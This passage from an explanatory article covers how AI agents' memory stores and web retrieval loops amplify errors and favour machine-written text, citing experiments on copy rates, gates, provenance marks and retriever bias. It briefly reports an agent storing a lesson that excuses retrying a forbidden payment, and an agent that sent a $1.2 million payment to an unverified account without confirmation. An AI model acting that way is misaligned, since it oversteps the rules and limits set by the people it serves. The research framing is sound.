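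This split was typical. Of 220 runs that started 90% false, 39 ended with a false share of 31% or less, 173 ended above 51%, and only eight ended in between, where an even spread would have put about 45. The average final false share was 79%, but only 18 runs finished within ten points of it. In 20 Gemma runs that started 10% false, the average final share was 46%, but none ended between 31% and 51%. An operator who monitors the average error rate across many customers' stores could see a moderate figure when some stores are nearly clean and others are nearly all wrong.

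The gap appears because the model copies more when it reads more false entries. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a coin that came up "false" 30% of the time whatever the store contained, more than a third of the runs ended in a similar middle range.

The experiment doesn't fully explain why a run goes one way or the other. The direction after the first few steps predicted the outcome in 12 of 15 runs, and the direction at step 30 predicted it no better. In one set of runs, the choice of topic accounted for 69% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model for 14%. Since the companies are fictional, a model has no factual basis for choosing 28.35 over 28.36, and it may favour one number for some accidental reason. If so, a store that became free of errors in this experiment did so by luck, not because its agent detected them.

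### Real facts and better-known models

To test the threshold on real facts, the researchers took the capitals of 36 places from Wikidata and used another real capital as the false answer for each. The 360 runs used two small models, Granite and Ministral, and started from stores that were 10% false. Comparing the copy rate c with 12.5% gave the right direction of change in 353 runs.

The copy rate came from the same runs whose direction it was supposed to predict, so the result wasn't a forecast. Only about 19 of the 360 runs ended mostly false, so always guessing that the false share would fall would have been right about 340 times. The threshold is consistent with the behaviour of stores on real facts, but the result is weak evidence that an operator could use it to predict trouble.

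Models are less likely to repeat a false entry when they know the subject well. When all eight retrieved entries were false, the models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the third of facts they knew least well and 41% for the third they knew best. About 17% of runs on real capitals that began 90% false ended mostly false. With fictional companies, 70% of runs with one of the same two models and 82% with the other ended mostly false. A support agent's notes on a customer's plan, devices and past faults are more like the fictional companies, because the model has no knowledge of its own to check them against.

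Chen and colleagues expected stronger models to do better, with fewer than half of their stores ending mostly false. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on fictional companies, 20 times each, starting from stores that were 90% false. Claude's store ended mostly false every time and GPT-4o's 14 times, a combined rate of 85%. Those models date from 2025 and 2024, so the figure may not hold for current ones. A model that reads seven entries for one number and one for another, with no other information, has good grounds for choosing the majority, so the result shouldn't count as poor reasoning. The problem is that the model can't tell how many of the seven entries are its own earlier answers.

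### Spending checks early

One remedy is to have the agent occasionally check an outside record and store the verified answer. Chen and colleagues allowed 15 such checks in 150 steps and varied only their timing. At the start, 90% of the content in the stores was false. They ran each condition 15 times.

| Timing of the 15 checks | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| All at the start | 20% |
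| Evenly spaced | 33% |
| All at the end | 40% |
| No checks | 47% |

Adding a true entry to a store of n entries multiplies the false share by n/(n + 1). Adding 15 true entries to a store of 10 multiplies the share by 10/25, which reduces it from 90% to 36%. Adding the same 15 at the end, when the store has 145 entries, multiplies the share by 145/160, which reduces it from 90% to 82%. Early checks also change what the model reads at every later step. With 45 checks, 7% of runs ended with mostly false entries if the checks came first, and 47% if they came last, the same as with no checks. Larger experiments, with 220 runs per arm, confirmed that early checks worked better, although the size of the advantage was uncertain.

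This suggests that the support agent should look up the bill the first time a customer asks about her plan, before it stores any answer. A monthly audit with the same number of lookups would probably achieve less, unless it also retired incorrect notes, which the experiment didn't allow.

Another version of the experiment replaced one of the eight entries with a line showing the agent's own previous answer. This helped or made no difference for four of five models when the store began mostly true. When the store began mostly false, four models did about the same as before and one did worse.

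### Gates that compare a new entry with old ones

A consistency gate decides whether to store a new entry by checking whether it agrees with other information. Chen and colleagues tested a simple gate that stored an answer only if it matched the majority of the retrieved entries. For each of the five models, the gate helped or made no difference when the store began mostly true, but hurt or made no difference when it began mostly false. If the agent retrieves six false entries and two true ones but still gives the true answer, the gate keeps that answer out of the store because it disagrees with the majority. In a repeat with three models, the final share of false entries averaged between 73% and 93% without the gate and 99% with it.

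A better gate compares the new entry with its source text. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) has a model rate five times, from 0 to 1, how well a source passage supports an extracted fact, and stores the fact only if the ratings average at least 0.7. If the passage says Alice graduated in 2012, the gate should reject "Alice graduated in 2015" even if many stored entries agree with it. In a test on synthetic passages where half the candidate facts were false, 1.2% of the stored facts were false, and the gate rejected no correct facts.

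Results on real conversations were much weaker. In one set, the gate admitted 15 of 50 planted errors and rejected 21 of 50 correct facts. In another, it admitted 22 of 41 errors and 38 of 41 correct facts. Before these tests, Zhang and Li put the correct facts into memory, which the gate consulted for support. The figures therefore don't show how well the gate would work if most of that memory were already wrong.

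Even a perfect gate would catch only extraction mistakes. If the agent reads a false note and copies it faithfully, the note fully supports the new entry. To interrupt the loop, the gate has to compare the entry with the original observation, such as the customer's message or the bill, and never with a note the agent derived from it.

### What this means for a discount on machine-written entries

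Chen and colleagues also wrote each entry's origin beside it, expecting this to help stores whose entries were mostly false at the start. It helped for two of five models, fewer than the four they had set as the minimum. The copy rate fell from 80% to 22% in one model but rose from 31% to 58% in another.

They then varied how well the marks matched the truth. In all five models, contamination was lowest with accurate marks, higher with scrambled ones and highest with misleading ones. Scrambled marks were also harmful, with results closer to those of misleading marks than to those of accurate ones. Results at two intermediate levels of accuracy didn't fit a smooth trend, so nobody yet knows how accurate marks must be to help.

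In a self-reading loop, true and false notes carry the same mark, "written by the agent". A blanket discount on machine-written entries therefore can't favour the agent's true notes over its false ones. It only shifts weight towards the entries that were there first. Suppose a store holds ten statements by people and 30 notes by the agent, and the operator gives each note a trust weight of 0.2:

| People's statements | Agent's notes | False share, equal weights | False share, notes at 0.2 |
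|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 false | 20 of 30 false | 52.5% | 31% |
| 9 of 10 false | 3 of 30 false | 30% | 60% |

The discount helps in the first case and does harm in the second, so it is only as good as the statements it favours.

In the second case, the agent's notes deserve their full weight only if the agent looked up the bill each time. They should then outweigh the people's recollections, even though a model wrote them. If the agent only reread the store, its notes contain no evidence of their own and are right only by luck. A rule that gives an entry no extra weight for repeating what the agent had read, and full credit for any new check, would be sounder than a blanket discount. The parent links and support records described earlier provide the information needed for this rule, which an author label alone does not. An operator may still want a stricter demotion threshold for notes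 that the agent can easily recreate, but this would not imply that those notes are less reliable.

### Ranked search changes the outcome

The threshold assumes that the agent draws at random from all entries on a topic, but real systems usually rank entries by similarity. Chen and colleagues found that in stores that began 10% false, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% with random draws to 3% when an embedding model ranked the entries. In stores that began 90% false, it rose from 93% to 100%. These figures come from three models with ten runs each per setting.

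Ranking seems to have this effect because it keeps returning the same entries. In a preliminary check, the agent got the same eight entries at 59 of 59 consecutive steps, while random draws never produced the same set twice in a row. With ranking, new notes therefore rarely reach the model, and the earliest entries determine the outcome. But this explanation remains tentative, because when the researchers mixed fixed and random entries in different proportions, the results followed the amount of variation less closely than predicted.

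Similarity search couldn't have picked out the true entries anyway. The question about a company's revenue doesn't contain the number, so "28.35 million" and "28.36 million" match it almost equally well. The same is true of "covered" and "not covered" in the customer's case.

An operator therefore can't apply the 12.5% figure to an ordinary memory product. The experiments also covered one topic at a time, with one new entry per step. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its authors plan to release their data and advance predictions only after acceptance, so outsiders can't yet confirm what they predicted beforehand.

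### Stores that replace entries

Many memory systems overwrite an old entry when a new one arrives. A simple model shows the difference. If each update turns a true entry false with probability a and a false entry true with probability b, the false share settles at

a / (a + b)

With a = 2% and b = 8%, the share of false entries settles at 20%, whatever its starting value. If the agent never corrects anything, b is zero, and in the long run every entry is false. Chen and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues that finds a steady error rate of this kind in agent memories that update or replace a fixed set of entries. Chen and colleagues stress that neither result carries over to the other kind of store.

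Replacing old entries keeps copies of a mistake from outnumbering correct entries, but one bad update can erase the only true entry. Keeping the replaced versions in an archive that the agent doesn't search would avoid both problems but require more storage.

A store that keeps only one conclusion can also sustain an error without any copying. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stores "API X failed" after one failed attempt to use an outside service. The agent then avoids the service, so it never sees the successful call that would prove the note wrong. *Belief Memory* proposes storing several possible conclusions, each with a probability that the system updates as observations arrive. But if the system counts rereading a note as an observation, the probability it assigns to a false conclusion can rise through repetition alone.

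### Mistakes that become lessons

Agents also store advice to themselves, and that advice can repeat the error it should have corrected. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) calls this the self-confirmation trap. In its example, an agent tries to pay for changes to a reservation with travel certificates, which the rules forbid, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order, so it stores advice to reorder them and try the same payment again.

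The definition requires both evidence that the action was wrong, such as a rule or an error message, and a stored lesson that recommends or excuses the action. An accurate note that the payment failed doesn't qualify. The trap is narrower than the loop that Chen and colleagues studied, in which the agent never received feedback that it was wrong. It is also easier to prevent, because the evidence against the lesson already exists. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, different agents attempt the task, a third party writes the lesson, and the lesson is stored only if all reviewers approve it. Since language models often share errors, reviewers who can see the rule and the rejection message are more useful than reviewers who read only the lesson.

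A lesson can also be correct and still mislead. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to go ahead without checking during a routine clean-up, and the agent notes "do not ask for confirmation". Later it sends a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Nobody attacked the agent, and the user did give the instruction, but the note left out the task it applied to, much as consolidation can leave out a speaker's doubt. Storing the task with the instruction might have helped, but correctly recording who gave it wouldn't have.

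### How this differs from model collapse

Model collapse can result from a training loop in which developers train each new model on the output of earlier ones. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the research, this loop can degrade models and reduce their coverage of rare cases. Developers can avoid collapse by keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it, or by correcting the output between rounds.

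An agent's store can go wrong even if it keeps all its original entries, because the agent reads only a handful at a time and each answer changes what it may read next. Training, by contrast, averages over a whole corpus, and developers can reuse the real data in every round. But damage to a store is easier to undo than damage to a trained model. The loop doesn't change the model, so an operator can retire the agent's notes and start again from the original observations, as long as the store still records which entries are notes and which are observations.

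## Machine-written text in sources that many systems share

An operator can label its own agent's notes but not the pages that strangers and other systems publish. When the mobile operator's agent searches the web for Swiss roaming terms, it may find a customer's forum post and an article that a language model wrote from that post. Even without labels or trust weights, the article can have more influence than the post. The retriever, which finds entries for the prompt, may rank the article higher, and the answering model may then rely on it more.

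### How retrievers learn to favour machine text

Source bias is the tendency of some retrieval models to rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. To measure it, researchers have a language model rewrite human passages without changing their content. They put both versions in one collection and run ordinary queries. A neutral retriever should rank each version above the other about equally often.

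Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, did this with passages from two datasets, SciFact (scientific claims) and NQ320K (search questions), and versions rewritten by Llama 2. They scored each ranking twice, once counting only the relevant human passages as correct and once counting only the machine versions. If H and M are the two scores, the preference is

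2(H − M) / (H + M) × 100%

A positive number means the retriever favours human text. The printed formula omits the factor of 2, but the reported figures include it. For example, the retriever ANCE put a relevant human passage first for 15.3% of SciFact queries and a relevant machine version first for 24.7%, which gives −47%, a preference for machine text.

Earlier work had found source bias in four retrievers, but all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large public set of search questions with passages that annotators marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl therefore compared retrievers before and after this training. The table gives the preference measured on the top-ranked result.

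| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever Hybrid TQGen+ | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever Hybrid All | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Before the training, the retrievers had no common preference. Afterwards, seven of the eight figures show a preference for machine text. Xion and Nejdl describe a consistent shift towards machine text, but three of the eight figures moved away from it, each from a very strong preference for it. The training also made some of the retrievers worse at finding relevant passages. AugTriever Hybrid TQGen+ put a relevant passage of either kind first for 46% of SciFact queries before the training and under 10% afterwards. Contriever is the better evidence, because its trained version is a standard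 public release that still retrieves well.

Other training data can produce the opposite preference. Contriever had a preference of +96.4 on NQ320K after training on human passages from that dataset, and −49.7 after training on Llama 2's versions of the same passages.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. They compared the shares of human and machine text in the top five results, giving more weight to higher places, on a scale from −1 (all machine) to 1 (all human). The five retrievers that had learned mainly from relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 combinations, with scores from −0.01 to −0.34. Results for the other eight varied. BCE, a general-purpose embedding model, favoured human text on 12 datasets, and SimCSE, which was trained without relevance labels,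 favoured it on 13.

When Huang and colleagues trained three of the unlabelled retrievers on MS MARCO, 34 of 42 scores moved towards machine text. The other eight had already favoured machine text and moved closer to neutral. After training, 38 of the 42 favoured machine text.

They attribute this to an unintended signal in the relevance labels. The passages that annotators marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest of MS MARCO and to use slightly rarer words, whatever the question. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to treat these features as signs of relevance will therefore also favor machine-written text.

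To test this, Huang and colleagues changed the passages that a retriever had to learn to reject. When annotators had marked these passages as relevant to other questions, the fluency signal was weak and the average preference was −0.023. When the passages came from the rest of the collection, the average preference was −0.109. However, the less biased retriever was also worse at finding relevant passages, and changing the rejected passages also changes how difficult the training is. Huang and colleagues therefore call the labels a plausible contributor, not the sole cause.

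They also tried a correction that requires no retraining. It averages the difference between the vectors of machine and human versions of the same passages, scales the result to a length of 1 to get a direction n, and removes that direction from each entry's vector v:

v′ = v − (v · n) n

On five datasets, this reduced the average preference of five retrievers by between 33% and 90%.

Researchers had earlier proposed that retrievers favor machine text because they treat predictable text as relevant. Machine text usually has lower perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with each retriever's own encoder and checked whether the more predictable version in a pair also got the higher relevance score. For Contriever on SciFact, it did so in 42% of pairs before training on MS MARCO and 46% after, both below the 50% expected by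 chance. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, Huang and colleagues found correlations between perplexity and score of only −0.021 to −0.033, which account for at most about 0.1% of the variation. A difference in perplexity is therefore almost no help in predicting which of two pages a retriever will rank first.

An operator can't assume its retriever favours either kind of text, but it can check by running the paired test on its own help pages. With a neutral retriever, the machine version should rank first in about 45% to 55% of 400 pairs. A result well outside that range means the retriever is applying an unintended trust weight.

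### Which passage the answering model follows

Two studies from 2024 had conflicting results on whether answering models also favour machine text. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models questions with two passages each, one written by a model for that question and one retrieved from Wikipedia. Only one of the two passages led to the correct answer. The models were right 71% to 95% of the time when the generated passage did, but only 15% to 22% of the time when the retrieved passage did.

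The preference for generated passages remained when they contradicted the answer the model gave from memory, so agreement with the model's own beliefs doesn't explain it. Two other differences seem to matter more. The generated passages shared more words with the question, and they were complete texts, whereas the retrieval system had cut Wikipedia articles into pieces of about 100 words. On one dataset, when the retrieved passage was correct, GPT-3.5 still followed the generated one about seven times as often. When Tan and colleagues used generated passages cut from longer texts to a similar length, the ratio fell to about three.

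In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase human passages, so that both versions contained the same facts. Neither model consistently favoured its own paraphrases when it answered questions. When the human passage was true and the model's own was false, the models followed the human one 67% to 81% of the time.

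The title overstates the result somewhat. When the human-written passage and the one GPT-3.5 had generated were both false, GPT-3.5 followed its own 64% of the time on one dataset. When both passages gave the same answer, the researchers asked the model which one it had used, and its reply may be wrong.

A smaller test in the same study helps explain the disagreement with Tan and colleagues. Using 100 passages, the researchers had models write new texts from a question and its answer instead of paraphrasing. GPT-3.5 preferred these texts 86% of the time on one dataset and 75% on the other, while Llama 2 preferred them 38% and 57% of the time. GPT-3.5 seems to have favoured text that answers the question directly, as a model's reply to that question would. If so, a machine paraphrase of the forum post should have little advantage over the post, but an article headed "Does your plan cover Switzerland?"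 could have a large one.

Later work supports part of this explanation. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested four answering models on 2,391 factual questions, using Wikipedia articles in 14 forms, some of them rewritten by Gemma 3 or Llama 3.3. Accuracy depended mainly on whether the rewritten text still contained the answer. When the researchers controlled for this, the models did no better with machine-written versions. But all five articles in a prompt had the same form, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a prompt contains both human and machine versions.

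Machine-written articles did compete with original pages in *RAG Collapse*, an August preprint by two employees of the company Graphite Growth. Druck and Smith (2026) had current models, including GPT-5.2, answer a question from web pages, turned the answer into an online article, and added that article to the pages for the next round. The models cited these articles more often than the original pages, including machine-written originals, even after the study controlled for quality.

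Druck and Smith conclude that models prefer their own answers in their own style. That may be right, but each article expanded an answer to the same question the model was then asked again, so it matched the question as closely as the generated passages of 2024 did. Controlling for quality may not remove that advantage. Druck and Smith also asked questions with no single correct answer, such as who the best streamers on the video platform Twitch are, whereas Ross and colleagues asked for facts. A model may be more easily swayed when the text doesn't contain a definite answer.

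### How a public loop closes

These preferences matter more when agents' answers end up in the pages that agents read. Suppose the operator's agent wrongly tells a customer that her plan covers Switzerland, and she repeats this on a forum. A comparison site's model writes an article from her post, and the operator's agent finds the article when the next customer asks the same question. In the private loop described earlier, the operator could retire its agent's notes and start again from the original observations, but it has no such control over somebody else's article, which also has no parent link to the agent's answer.

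A simple model shows how far errors can build up. Let m be the share of new entries that only repeat what the writer has read, and let the rest be based on fresh checks, of which a share h are false. A repeating entry copies true and false claims in proportion to their numbers, and it turns a true claim false with probability e. If f is the current share of false entries, the next entry is false with probability

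(1 − m)h + m(f + e(1 − f))

The false share stops changing when this equals f, which gives

f = ((1 − m)h + me) / ((1 − m) + me)

With h = 10% and e = 2%, the false share settles at 12% if half of new entries are repetition, 24% if nine in ten are, and 70% if 99 in 100 are. These figures are illustrative and assume that nobody notices and corrects a mistake, but they show that even a modest flow of fresh checks limits the false share. An AI model can make a fresh check by opening the operator's price list, for example. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum is only repeating it.

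### Ten rounds of the Spiral of Silence

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated such a loop with 200 questions from each of four datasets. They began with a collection of human text and added answers that five language models had written without any documents. In each later round, the models answered the questions using text retrieved from the collection, and the software added their answers to it. The experiment ran for ten rounds with ten retrieval set-ups.

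After the first round, machine text filled 20% to 58% of the top five places with BM25, a keyword-matching method, and 81% to 86% with the embedding model BGE. By the tenth round, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results on every dataset. If each of the five models added one text per question in every round, there were by then 50 machine texts for each question, just enough to fill the top 50, so nearly all of them outranked nearly all the human texts. A real collection may contain fewer machine texts on each question.

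The new text helped retrieval at first. On the quiz dataset TriviaQA, the share of questions with a correct answer in BM25's top five results rose from 62.5% to 82%. But between the first round and the last, this share fell by an average of 21.4% on one dataset and 19.4% on another. The models' answers stayed about as accurate as before.

Accuracy held because the correct evidence disappeared mainly from the results for questions that the models were already getting wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the top five results contain the correct answer for those 60 and for 20 of the others, so retrieval succeeds on 80. If machine text pushes out the correct pages for those 20, retrieval succeeds on only 60, but the model still answers 60 correctly. However, a better model, or a person reading the results, can no longer find the answers to the other 20.

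### Search results that fill with machine text

In the peer-reviewed study *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. For each of 1,000 questions, they took ten pages from a Google search and added as many as 20 articles, one at a time. GPT-5-nano wrote each article by combining some of the original pages, using keywords chosen to help the article rank well.

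| Machine share of all pages | Machine share of BM25's top ten | Machine share of cited pages | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% |
| 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
| 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |

When machine-written pages made up half of all pages, they took 68% of the top-ten places, or odds of about 2.1 to 1, compared with the half that a neutral ranking would have given them. When they made up 67% of all pages, their odds of appearing in the top ten were again about twice what a neutral ranking would give. This factor of two works much like a trust weight, although nobody set it.

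Some of this advantage may be justified, because a language model that served as judge found the correct answer in 67% of the machine articles and 52% of the original pages. In a second scenario, the same model wrote misleading articles without using the original pages, and only 38% of these were correct. They made up 67% of all pages, but BM25 gave them only 19% of the top ten places and a ranker based on a language model gave them almost none, so machine authorship alone was not enough for a high rank.

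Accuracy stays stable in the first scenario, so it doesn't reflect the loss of independent evidence. The 20 articles all came from the same ten pages, so their agreement adds no support beyond what those pages already provide.

The simulations by Druck and Smith show a different kind of loss, called collapse, in which the model gives essentially the same answer every time. This happened in 79.6% of 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions. In one experiment, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22% to 89%. In another, on a question about Twitch streamers, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none after five rounds. Repeated runs ended with different streamers, so chance helped determine which ones remained. No collapse occurred without the models' own articles.

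A uniform answer isn't necessarily wrong. The simulations also added no new human-written pages, which might have slowed the shift toward uniform answers. For a support agent, the likely harm is that it always recommends the same fix for a lost signal and stops mentioning others that work for some phones.

### What has been observed outside simulations

Evidence from systems in use covers only parts of this loop. In January 2026, Druck and Smith collected pages that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews had cited in answers to their questions. They report that a substantial share of these pages were machine-written, according to the detector GPTZero. That share includes pages the detector rated "Mixed", so it may include human articles that a model only helped to edit.

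This shows that machine-written pages reach the prompts of widely used chatbots, but not that the chatbots prefer them to equally good human-written pages, that the pages are wrong, or that any of them began as a chatbot's answer.

Graphite's own earlier research, as Druck and Smith summarise it, found that websites now publish as many machine-written articles as human ones. That figure also depends on a detector, and it counts what people publish, not what search engines return or anyone reads. *Spiral of Silence* cites a 2020 forecast that synthetic content could make up as much as 90% of the web by 2026. An even split among new articles is well short of that, although new articles are only part of the web.

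AI writers on Community Notes are enrolled separately, so their notes can be counted without a detector. They wrote 7.4% of the notes that Purnell analysed. The share of machine text is probably higher, since people can also draft notes with a chatbot. The contrast with new web articles suggests that an operator should estimate the share separately for each site its agent reads.

### Reading a page whose origin is unknown

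An operator often can't find out who wrote a page, but it can limit what the agent concludes from it. For example, it can keep dated snapshots, which are copies of pages saved with the date the system fetched them. If the operator's agent first mentioned Swiss cover in May, a page saved in March can't have taken the claim from the agent. If the claim appears on the page only in June, the agent should treat it as a possible repetition of its own answer. Snapshots are less useful for facts that change, because a copy from last December can't show that the operator dropped Switzerland in January.

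The agent can also require a traceable primary source. For the terms of a plan, that is the operator's own notice. The agent should open the notice and check that it contains the claim, because a link alone proves little. Until then, it should treat the article only as a lead. Some claims have no such document to check. If a customer posts that her phone lost its signal in Zurich, her post is the primary source, and an article that repeats it should rank no higher.

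Yu and colleagues propose checking pages before they enter the search index and flagging those that read fluently but cite few sources. They also suggest a filter based on perplexity, which would share the limits of any detector that relies on a page's wording. They did not include either proposal in their experiment.

An agent can deal with volume by accepting only one entry, or a few, from each root source, which is the earliest page from which the others derive. If it finds a forum post and three articles based on it, a limit of one stops the articles from counting as extra evidence.

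Finding the root is harder on the web than in the agent's own store, where the software can record parent links. Pages that link to the same post or repeat the same unusual mistake probably share a root, but text that a model has combined from several pages is harder to trace. When the agent has both an article and the pages it was based on, it should usually keep the pages rather than the article. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, answers from the ten original pages were about as accurate as answers from mostly machine-written results.

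A cap of one can still admit the agent's own published answer, and Druck and Smith found that even one such page can start a collapse. The operator should log what its agent tells the public and exclude pages that repeat it without a source of their own. The log will catch copied text fairly reliably, but it will miss many answers that customers retell in their own words.
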